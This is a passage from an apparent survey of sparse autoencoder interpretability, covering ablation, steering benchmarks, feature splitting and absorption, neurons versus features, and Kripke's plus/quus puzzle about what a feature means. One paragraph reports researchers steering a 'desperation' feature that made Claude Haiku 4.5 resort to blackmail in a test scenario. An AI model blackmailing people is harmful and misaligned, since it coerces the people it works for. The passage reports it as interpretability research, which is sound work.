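Ablation can also understate a feature's role. Suppose a feature of strength s adds s to the logit of the right answer, and a later backup feature adds ReLU(3 − s). Normally s is 3, so the feature contributes 3 and the backup contributes 0. Ablating the feature sets s to 0, so the backup contributes 3. The logit is the same, although the feature supplied all of it in the normal run.

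Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, which found components in large language models that are normally dormant but become active when a researcher ablates an earlier one. GPT-2 Small has a group of backup attention heads for the task with the names.

If researchers know where the backup is, they can hold it at 0, its normal value, while ablating the feature. In the example, the logit then falls from 3 to 0. If they don't know where it is, they can hold all later components at their normal values, but this measures only the feature's direct effect on the output. It would miss most of what a lookup feature in Haiku does, because that feature works mainly through the sum features after it. Raising the feature's strength can also reveal a connection that ablation hid. At s = 5, the backup still adds 0, so the logit rises to 5.

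### Features that track the input and features that shape the output

Failed steering can also have a simpler cause. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. They sampled 100 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each one, they multiplied the feature's direction by the model's output weights and kept the 20 tokens whose logits it raises most. They then calculated two scores:

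- **Input score:** the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.
- **Output score:** the effect of raising the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They took the list's best-ranked token and multiplied its probability by (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size), then subtracted the same quantity for the run without the edit.

A feature at layer 8 for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly 0. Steering strongly with it produced "school school school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The hair feature, at layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

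In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words that commonly follow the tokens on the list. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses".

The output score has two weaknesses as a measure of a feature's role. The edit adds the feature at ten times the strength of the most active feature on the prompt, far beyond the natural range. The score also relies on a feature always promoting the same tokens, but the copying features that Hoang and colleagues studied had diffuse effects, and a feature for addition has no numbers to add after "In my experience,". Those copying features came from layer 12 of 26, in the middle of the model, where Arad and colleagues found low values for both scores.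 A low output score there may only mean that the feature acts through later features.

Arad and colleagues also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that a feature's description should cover both the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes.

### Reading a role from the weights

A feature's connections can suggest its role before anyone changes it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026) derives these connections from the weights of the SAE and the model, without running the model on any text. The weights include those of attention heads, which compare a "query" from each token with "keys" from the tokens before it and bring in information from the tokens whose keys match.

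| Feature's weights | Model's weights | What the product shows |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
| Decoder | Output weights | Which next tokens it makes more likely |
| Decoder | Queries in the next layer | Whether it changes what a token looks for in the earlier text |
| Decoder | Keys in the next layer | Whether it changes how much attention later tokens pay to this one |

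To find features with a clear token-level meaning, the researchers took the ten tokens that each feature promotes most. A feature passed if these tokens were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average, 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend on the researchers' choice to set each threshold at the median of one layer. The trend across layers was more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in early layers promoted a coherent set of tokens, but over 50% did in the last layer.

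To test these predictions by ablation, they paired each of 100 features per layer that had passed with one that had failed, was active on the same token and had a direction of the same length. Ablating the feature that had passed had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the features that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This confirms that the weights predict a direct effect, though the test used the prompt on which each feature was most active.

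The attention results matter more for functions. Some features made a token concentrate almost all its attention on a few others. In each test, the median effect of ablating these features on the attention pattern was at least 43 times that of ablating their matched partners. Such a feature could help a model fetch the right number or word without promoting any token itself, and its label would probably be poor. But the method measures effects only one layer ahead, so it can't show what the model does with the fetched information.

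### Following the connections further

To explain the two features for green, Anthropic ranked the later features that each one influences, weighting each connection by how often the features it joins are active together. The feature whose suppression had no effect was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as 00FF00 for green. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore tried a prompt asking for the hex value of green, and suppressing the feature connected to colour codes changed the answer to the code for blue.

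They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, using different information about them. The score is (rank of the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

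| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

For these deliberately difficult groups, the strongest examples were hardly better than guessing. Downstream features helped, but even with all the information, the right feature among five candidates would rank about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

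Researchers steered several features for desperation to see which could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only steering that feature produced blackmail. Features for doing addition and for discussing it might be separable in the same way.

### Steering with features and with simpler methods

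If a feature is how the model itself represents a concept, steering with it should work at least as well as steering with a direction found by simpler means. The usual comparison is the difference-in-means direction, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Wu and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero.

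| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 (a language model as judge) | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering, as expected if detecting and producing a concept are different roles. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the poor result to the features' labels, which tend to describe single tokens.

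Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features, and kept only those with a high output score. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the score to two or three times the original result:

| Steering in Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
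| Difference-in-means, original benchmark | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Much of the improvement came from rerunning the experiment, perhaps because the instructions differed or the judge was unstable. Selection alone multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose features score poorly, while the difference-in-means scores cover all concepts. So the reply shows that some features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good one for any given concept.

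Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features of Gemma-2-9B by matching them to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best pairs from each site. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but less well than prompting. Removing the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. What a feature responded to was a better guide to its effects here than in Arad and colleagues' work, perhaps because Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to whole posts on a topic, not to single tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing features only by their statistical link to a behaviour is suboptimal, and suggests adding neighbouring features that share the concept.

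*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, difference-in-means averaged 84.5 out of 100 over 32 languages, and the version that used an SAE averaged 42.3. The researchers found the SAE direction by subtracting the average feature strengths for one language from those for another. Decoding the result gives the difference between the average *rebuilt* activations, so the direction omits any difference between the languages that is in the reconstruction error. The researchers added the error back during steering, but that doesn't restore what the direction omits. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the best results came from different layers, 20 for difference-in-means and 25 for the SAE, and that SAEs were available for only five layers. The comparison therefore can't show that the SAE caused the lower score.

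Templeton and colleagues' earlier comparison favoured SAE features, but it used only a few examples per concept for the simpler method, while *CLaS-Bench* used 10 million tokens per language. An SAE may be most useful for steering when examples are scarce.

Both benchmarks score responses for including a concept or using a language, not for performing an operation. A feature that made a model mention addition could therefore score well without making the model add. A comparable test for an addition feature would give the model many multiplication problems, steer with the feature and with a difference-in-means direction, and count how often each produces the sum of the numbers in the problem.

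## Are features the model's own units or products of the method?

Each steering test covers only one feature. A more ambitious claim is that SAE features are the natural units of a model's computation, and that a large enough dictionary would contain all of them. If so, the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet exists because the model represents addition as a single unit. Alternatively, the feature may be a convenient way to reconstruct activations, and another dictionary for the same model might divide them differently and have no addition feature.

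*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that it is the only correct set, nothing is missing from it, and none of its units breaks down into smaller ones.

### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence for natural units is a comparison with neurons. The residual stream collects the outputs of all earlier MLPs, so an SAE might just rediscover single neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested this by correlating a random subset of the features in their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers also inspected some of the best matches by hand and found that the feature and the neuron had almost nothing in common.

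Another test compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each and used it to predict activity on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average, and they also did better on the specificity rubric. Because the samples were random, the result is more representative than hand-picked cases like the addition feature.

Still, the comparison shows only that features are easier to describe than neurons. It doesn't include other dictionaries, so it can't show that a different one would do worse. The 82% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A feature that was exactly the sum of 12 independent neurons with equal variance would have a correlation of 1/√12, or about 0.29, with each of them. It would count as having no matching neuron, even though the 12 neurons together explain it completely.

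### Splitting and absorption

In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an early case in which one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

In feature absorption, a broad feature remains but doesn't activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example based on work by Chanin and colleagues: a feature for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

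In code, the two effects might look like this:

| Line of code | Small dictionary | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| def area(r): (Python) | function definition | Python function definition | function definition |
| double area(double r) { (Java) | function definition | Java function definition | function definition |
| def test_area(): (Python) | function definition | Python function definition | test function only |

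Splitting does little harm, because the narrower features together still cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice. The feature in the last column would have excellent top examples and perfect specificity, and the label "function definition" would seem right until someone tried a test function and found that the feature didn't fire.

The sparsity penalty favours absorption. Let g be the direction for "function definition" and t the direction for "test", both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary definition has the activation g, and a test function has g + t. Two features along g and t rebuild the test function with strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single feature along (g + t)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with a strength of 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the general feature stays at 0 on test functions. Its encoder can produce this by computing g · x − t · x, which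 is 1 on ordinary definitions and 0 on test functions.

The model's own activation still contains g on the test function, and later layers may rely on it. Ablating the general feature there would change nothing, because its strength is already 0. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against taking an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could have such gaps too, for example on functions named "total". The published tests use placeholder names like bar and foo, so they wouldn't reveal such a gap.

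### Dictionaries of different sizes

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They then moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They call a feature novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary. Adding a novel feature usually improved the reconstruction. Adding a feature with a close counterpart usually made it worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. They had to replace the counterpart with the new feature instead.

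Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel, meaning they had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was active on "make sure", and the nearest feature in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was incomplete because it was missing information.

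A different problem with larger dictionaries is that their features may not be atomic. Some of these features resembled several features in a smaller dictionary. The sparsity penalty should produce such features, since combining "Python" and "function definition" into one feature reduces total activation strength by as much as combining "function definition" and "test".

The researchers tested this with a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's features instead of on activations. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304, using about four dictionary entries for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts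 also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

This shows that many features are combinations of simpler directions, but the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so something specific to Einstein may well remain. The model could also use "Einstein" as a single unit even though its direction overlaps with those for science and fame. Leask and colleagues conclude that the best dictionary size depends on the task. For addition, a small dictionary might have one feature for functions that add, while a large one might have separate features for adding prices, counters and coordinates, and neither would be the correct list.

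### Two runs on the same data

Dictionaries of different sizes could differ because the larger one has room for more features. To avoid this, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximise total similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

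After seven further runs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight, and the share was falling only slowly as the number of runs grew. Many of these unmatched features were hard to label, but some had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages, so anyone who trained only that other dictionary would not have found the first feature.

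Agreement depends on the method. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% overlap. Templeton and colleagues used the standard type for Claude 3 Sonnet, which should increase agreement, but their dictionaries are far larger than any in this comparison.

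SAEs also agree on more features when they are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared their features with those of a reference run trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference, and its label scores were sometimes better. Two dictionaries can therefore score similarly on the usual measures of quality even when few of their features strictly match.

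Ghosh and colleagues also showed that two runs must agree if both have enough data, training gets close to the best possible dictionary, and only one best dictionary exists, apart from the order of its features. Having enough data doesn't guarantee the other two conditions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs mainly to training, which can settle on many different solutions. But there may also be no single best dictionary, as when a model represents numbers as points on a circle.

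The differences between runs may matter less than the percentages suggest. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These features also fall into groups that span the same few dimensions in every run. If so, different runs find the same subspaces of the activation space but divide them into different features.

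### Known answers and random parts

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true units to compare a dictionary with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore began with artificial activations, each made by adding up about 20 of the same 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features, so each SAE had the right settings.

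When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as one would expect of concepts in real text, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well from the wrong directions, even when the right ones exist. These directions occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts, so we can infer little about language models from the exact percentages.

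Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE would look just as good on a model that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but were higher for the trained version in the smallest models. In a control where each token started from fresh random noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance.

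An untrained model can produce features that are easy to label because, in most of the random versions, a token still starts from the same list of numbers each time and random layers transform it in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "lion" or for the plus sign. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as features became less specific to single tokens, but stayed low in the random models.

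For functional concepts, this is a reason to distrust any evidence that could be explained by a single token. A plus-sign feature is not evidence of what a model has learned. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is different because its activity on a name depended on an earlier definition.

*Sanity Checks* also randomized parts of the SAE while leaving the language model unchanged. One version kept the feature directions at their random starting values throughout training, and another did the same with the encoder weights. In a third, "near-random" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

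| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature (guessing = 0.5) | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Near-random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on detection and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but these scores come from different baselines. No single random baseline matches trained SAEs on all three measures (detection, editing and reconstruction), and both fully random baselines do considerably worse on reconstruction and editing.

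The near-random version can also learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value equals 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can choose freely. The result can have a similarity of about 0.6 with any useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's good scores are therefore weak evidence that learning is unnecessary. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, its editing score was 0.68.

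The detection result is harder to dismiss. A dictionary with random directions contained single features that detected concepts nearly as well as the best trained features. With over 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The test covered concepts such as professions, news topics and programming languages, but no operations. For a feature like the one for addition, a useful extra control would be to search a partly random dictionary of the same size for a feature that passes the same tests.

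### Probes on features and probes on activations

If features were a model's natural units, a concept should be concentrated in a few of them, and a classifier should then need fewer examples to learn it from features than from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, designed a test with this in mind. Besides ordinary conditions, they tried four harder ones, in which the help from a good set of units should matter most:

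- **Few examples**, from 2 to 1,024.
- **Unequal classes**, with 5% to 95% of the examples positive.
- **Wrong labels** on up to half of the training examples.
- **A change in the data**, such as training on English text and testing on another language.

A fair comparison also has to account for the methods a researcher would otherwise use. For the first two conditions, and for ordinary ones, Kantamneni and colleagues started with a pool of five standard methods for raw activations, picked the best for each task on validation data, and measured its accuracy on test data. They then added classifiers based on SAE features to the pool and repeated the procedure. If the features help, the larger pool should do better.

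Adding SAE classifiers to the available options did not improve average performance. Under ordinary conditions, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With few examples or unequal classes, it picked SAE classifiers for up to 40 tasks, with no average gain. For wrong labels and changed data, the researchers compared a single SAE classifier with ordinary logistic regression, because validation data would have been misleading for choosing a classifier. The SAE classifier did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on changed data.

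Other studies have reported better results for SAE features. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the baselines, since an SAE classifier that combines information from all tokens has an advantage over a raw-activation classifier that reads only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the raw-activation classifier combine tokens in a comparable way, the advantage shrank.

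This is evidence against the claim that features are the best available units for arbitrary concepts, but some features could still be real units. An SAE loses some information when it rebuilds an activation, and the model may not use a human category such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. Features might do better on a concept the model needs for its own predictions, such as addition, than they did on average across the 113 tasks.

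### The features that dominate

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes five requirements for a dictionary to work as a set of "atomic interpretable units", meaning basic units that an explanation can refer to without dividing them further. Each concept should have only one feature, each feature should stand for only one concept, no concept should be missing, no feature should be permanently inactive, and few features should be active at once.

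Their main criticism is that the usual averages count every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activity. They define a feature's dominance on a token x as its share of the total strength:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

In the typical SAE studied, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, made up 7.8% of the total strength. In some SAEs, they made up more than 30%. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant, meaning their directions nearly duplicated those of other features. An SAE can therefore get a good average interpretability score even when the features that contribute most to each activation are the ones people understand least.

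This is compatible with Templeton and colleagues' finding that a feature's strongest activations fit its label best, because they compared strong and weak activity of the same feature, while Zhang and Wang compared different features. But dominance is only an indirect measure of importance, since a feature can be strongly active on every token without affecting the answer. Zhang and Wang note that their requirements are necessary for causal use but not sufficient.

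Their framework also assumes that each layer has a right number of concepts. A dictionary with too few features omits or mixes concepts, and one with too many contains duplicates or unused features. The experiments with different dictionary sizes give little reason to believe such a number exists. If "function definition" and "Python function definition" are both reasonable concepts, the right number depends on how much detail an explanation needs.

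### Better training and smaller claims

One reply to these results is that SAEs need better training. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption. They are trained as a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features.

The function example shows why this should help. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general feature, with direction g. On a test function, the activation is g + t. If the general feature is inactive, the smallest dictionary's error is ‖g + t‖² = 2. If it is active at strength 1, the error is ‖t‖² = 1. Training now favors keeping the general feature active on tests, and a later feature can add t.

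Matryoshka SAEs did no better than most other types on the artificial data in *Sanity Checks*, where they recovered 7% to 9% of the directions when some were much more common than others. However, none of those directions was a special case of another, so the experiment could not show whether nesting prevents absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not consistently reduce absorption. Researchers also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so what counts as a general feature still depends partly on that choice.

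The other reply is to drop the claim that features are natural units. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. That is enough for Peng and colleagues' case, mentioned earlier, for SAEs as a tool for discovery. Features in a dictionary may suggest that a model distinguishes functions that add from functions that multiply, and a researcher can then test this hypothesis with new programs and interventions. The hypothesis is still worth testing if another run has no such feature, and training several dictionaries will produce more hypotheses to test.

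This defence works for individual findings. But unreliable labels already make a missing feature weak evidence that the model lacks an operation, and the evidence is weaker still if dictionaries are incomplete and unstable.

### Neurons as an alternative

Neurons are part of the model and, unlike features, don't depend on a second round of training, so two people who study the same model will study the same neurons. Researchers gave up neurons because they seemed polysemantic, but several recent studies question how serious that problem is.

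Arora and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they built a complete method for tracing circuits from neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case for MLPs. MLPs are called memories here because a neuron's input weights act as a key that matches certain activations, and its output weights are the value it then adds.

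Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in his 15 October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, which Cammarata calls its two poles. According to the essay, as quoted on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in much larger models.

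On this account, most apparent polysemanticity comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning extends from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to base64 strings and to some Bengali text. This looked like an arbitrary mixture until Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words.

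The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was long cited as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support the new description better than a reinterpretation of the original pictures would, because the new description separates cases that "animal faces and cars" would group together.

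Cammarata worked on a 2023 OpenAI project that interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable, as they concern different models. A closer comparison is Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL, where about 70% of 500 random neurons had one main meaning, though this involves newer tools and possibly a different standard. If the estimate holds for the whole model, about 90,000 neurons still lack a single main meaning.

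According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update, said it defines a single meaning too loosely, and thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could play a quite different role when it is active with another neuron. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

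The dispute over the standard resembles the problem with labels. A neuron can more easily have "one main job with related offshoots" than a label that predicts its activity on new text, including hard cases. The second standard is closer to the one Templeton and colleagues applied to random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Both results could be true, because most neurons may have a recognisable theme while SAE features still have labels that predict their activity better than neurons' labels do.

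Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, most of the work of explaining a function would remain. Someone who had correctly labelled each of the 28 neurons that account for much of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B would still have to discover that the neurons jointly perform addition.

### Describing a whole activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, describe the whole activation in words instead of searching for units. Nobody has to choose a dictionary size, and there is no fixed list of features that could differ between runs.

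A description of the whole activation can express relations that separate labels miss, such as which number to add to which. But it doesn't identify a direction that a researcher could ablate, and it needs testing as much as any label does. One test could be modeled on the operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the description of the activation at the "=" in "36+59=" includes a sum that ends in 5, the descriptions for all other prompts with such sums should include this too, and the rest should not.

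## Can a single feature mean addition?

Suppose researchers had solved the practical problems, so that every training run found the same feature, its label passed every test, and later layers used it. The claim "this feature means addition" would still go beyond the tests, since they covered some thousands of sums and addition covers every pair of numbers. Philosophers have long argued about how a finite record can single out a rule with infinitely many cases, and their standard example is addition.

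### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "plus" for a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

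Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic does not dispute the arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but whether it is the right *answer* depends on which function the person meant by "+". The sceptic even grants the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, then asks them to name the fact that makes it true that they meant plus.

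The person might cite a rule learned earlier, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the person has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps "count" meant "quount", which departs from counting for larger heaps. Any further rule runs into the same problem. Kripke thought the quus hypothesis was wild and no doubt false, but he argued that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

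Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to 36 + 59, where Kripke's quus gives 5, so Haiku is not computing quus. But the bound of 57 in quus is arbitrary, and a version with the bound at 100 gives the same answers as addition on all 10,000 sums in Haiku's operand plots.

### Three contents for one feature

If a feature is active where a short program adds two small whole numbers with a plus sign and inactive where it multiplies them, the feature could represent at least three different things.

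| Code | "Addition" | "The + operator on numbers" | "Addition of small integers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | active | active | active |
| 3 * 4 | silent | silent | silent |
| sum([3, 4]) | active | silent | active |
| 3.5 + 0.25 | active | active | silent |
| two 30-digit numbers joined by + | active | active | silent |

A researcher could run the tests in the last three rows in an afternoon, and the results would distinguish the contents. If the feature is active on all three, the results fit "addition", but they also fit "addition of numbers with up to 30 digits". Activity on 60-digit numbers would rule out the 30-digit limit but not a 60-digit one. A rival content could also differ from addition in some other way that nobody has tested, such as by depending on the length of the program.

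Testing a model on every possible input would not settle whether a feature means addition. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so it can receive only finitely many texts. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to run. Even if we could run them all, the results would not distinguish addition from functions that differ from it only on numbers too long for the model to read.

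### Do the weights settle it?

Researchers studying a model have more than a record of its past answers. The weights of the model and the SAE determine how strongly the feature activates on any text the model can process, including texts nobody has tried. For example, a researcher can find out whether the feature is active on additions in very long programs by running the model on one.

The human version of this reply is dispositionalism, on which meaning addition by "+" consists in being disposed to answer with the sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person's dispositions are finite, as the record was. Kripke redefined quus to match addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have a disposition to add them, and to give 5 for larger ones. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri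 even though it would decay on the way there, so a person can have dispositions for sums they will never meet. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add large enough numbers. Boghossian's objection also applies to a model, because to say what Haiku would answer for numbers longer than its input limit, we have to imagine a larger model, and Haiku's weights don't determine which one.

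The weights also determine the model's errors as much as its right answers. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith never carries and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function Smith is disposed to compute, then Smith means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. On this view, nobody could make a systematic mistake.

The problem for a feature is that its behaviour doesn't determine its correctness conditions. Its behaviour is the set of texts on which it is active, and its correctness conditions are the texts on which it *ought* to be active, given what it means. Suppose a feature is active on every function that adds, except those named "total". If we describe it as "functions that add", it is mistakenly inactive on functions named "total". If we describe it as "functions that add and are not named total", it makes no mistake. The activations are the same under both descriptions,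 so we can't tell from them whether the feature is making a mistake.

### Where a mistake could come from

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to the book and in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) describes in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke argued that an object malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running, so we can't establish that a calculator multiplies just by saying that it would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. A machine that gives 0 for gigantic inputs is broken if it is meant to multiply, but it works perfectly if it is meant to be a "nultiplier", which gives 0 for those inputs. We know what the designers of an ordinary calculator intended, but we wouldn't know what an object that fell from the sky was supposed to do.

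Philosophers dispute this argument too. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of what it takes for a physical system to compute a function can avoid Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular.

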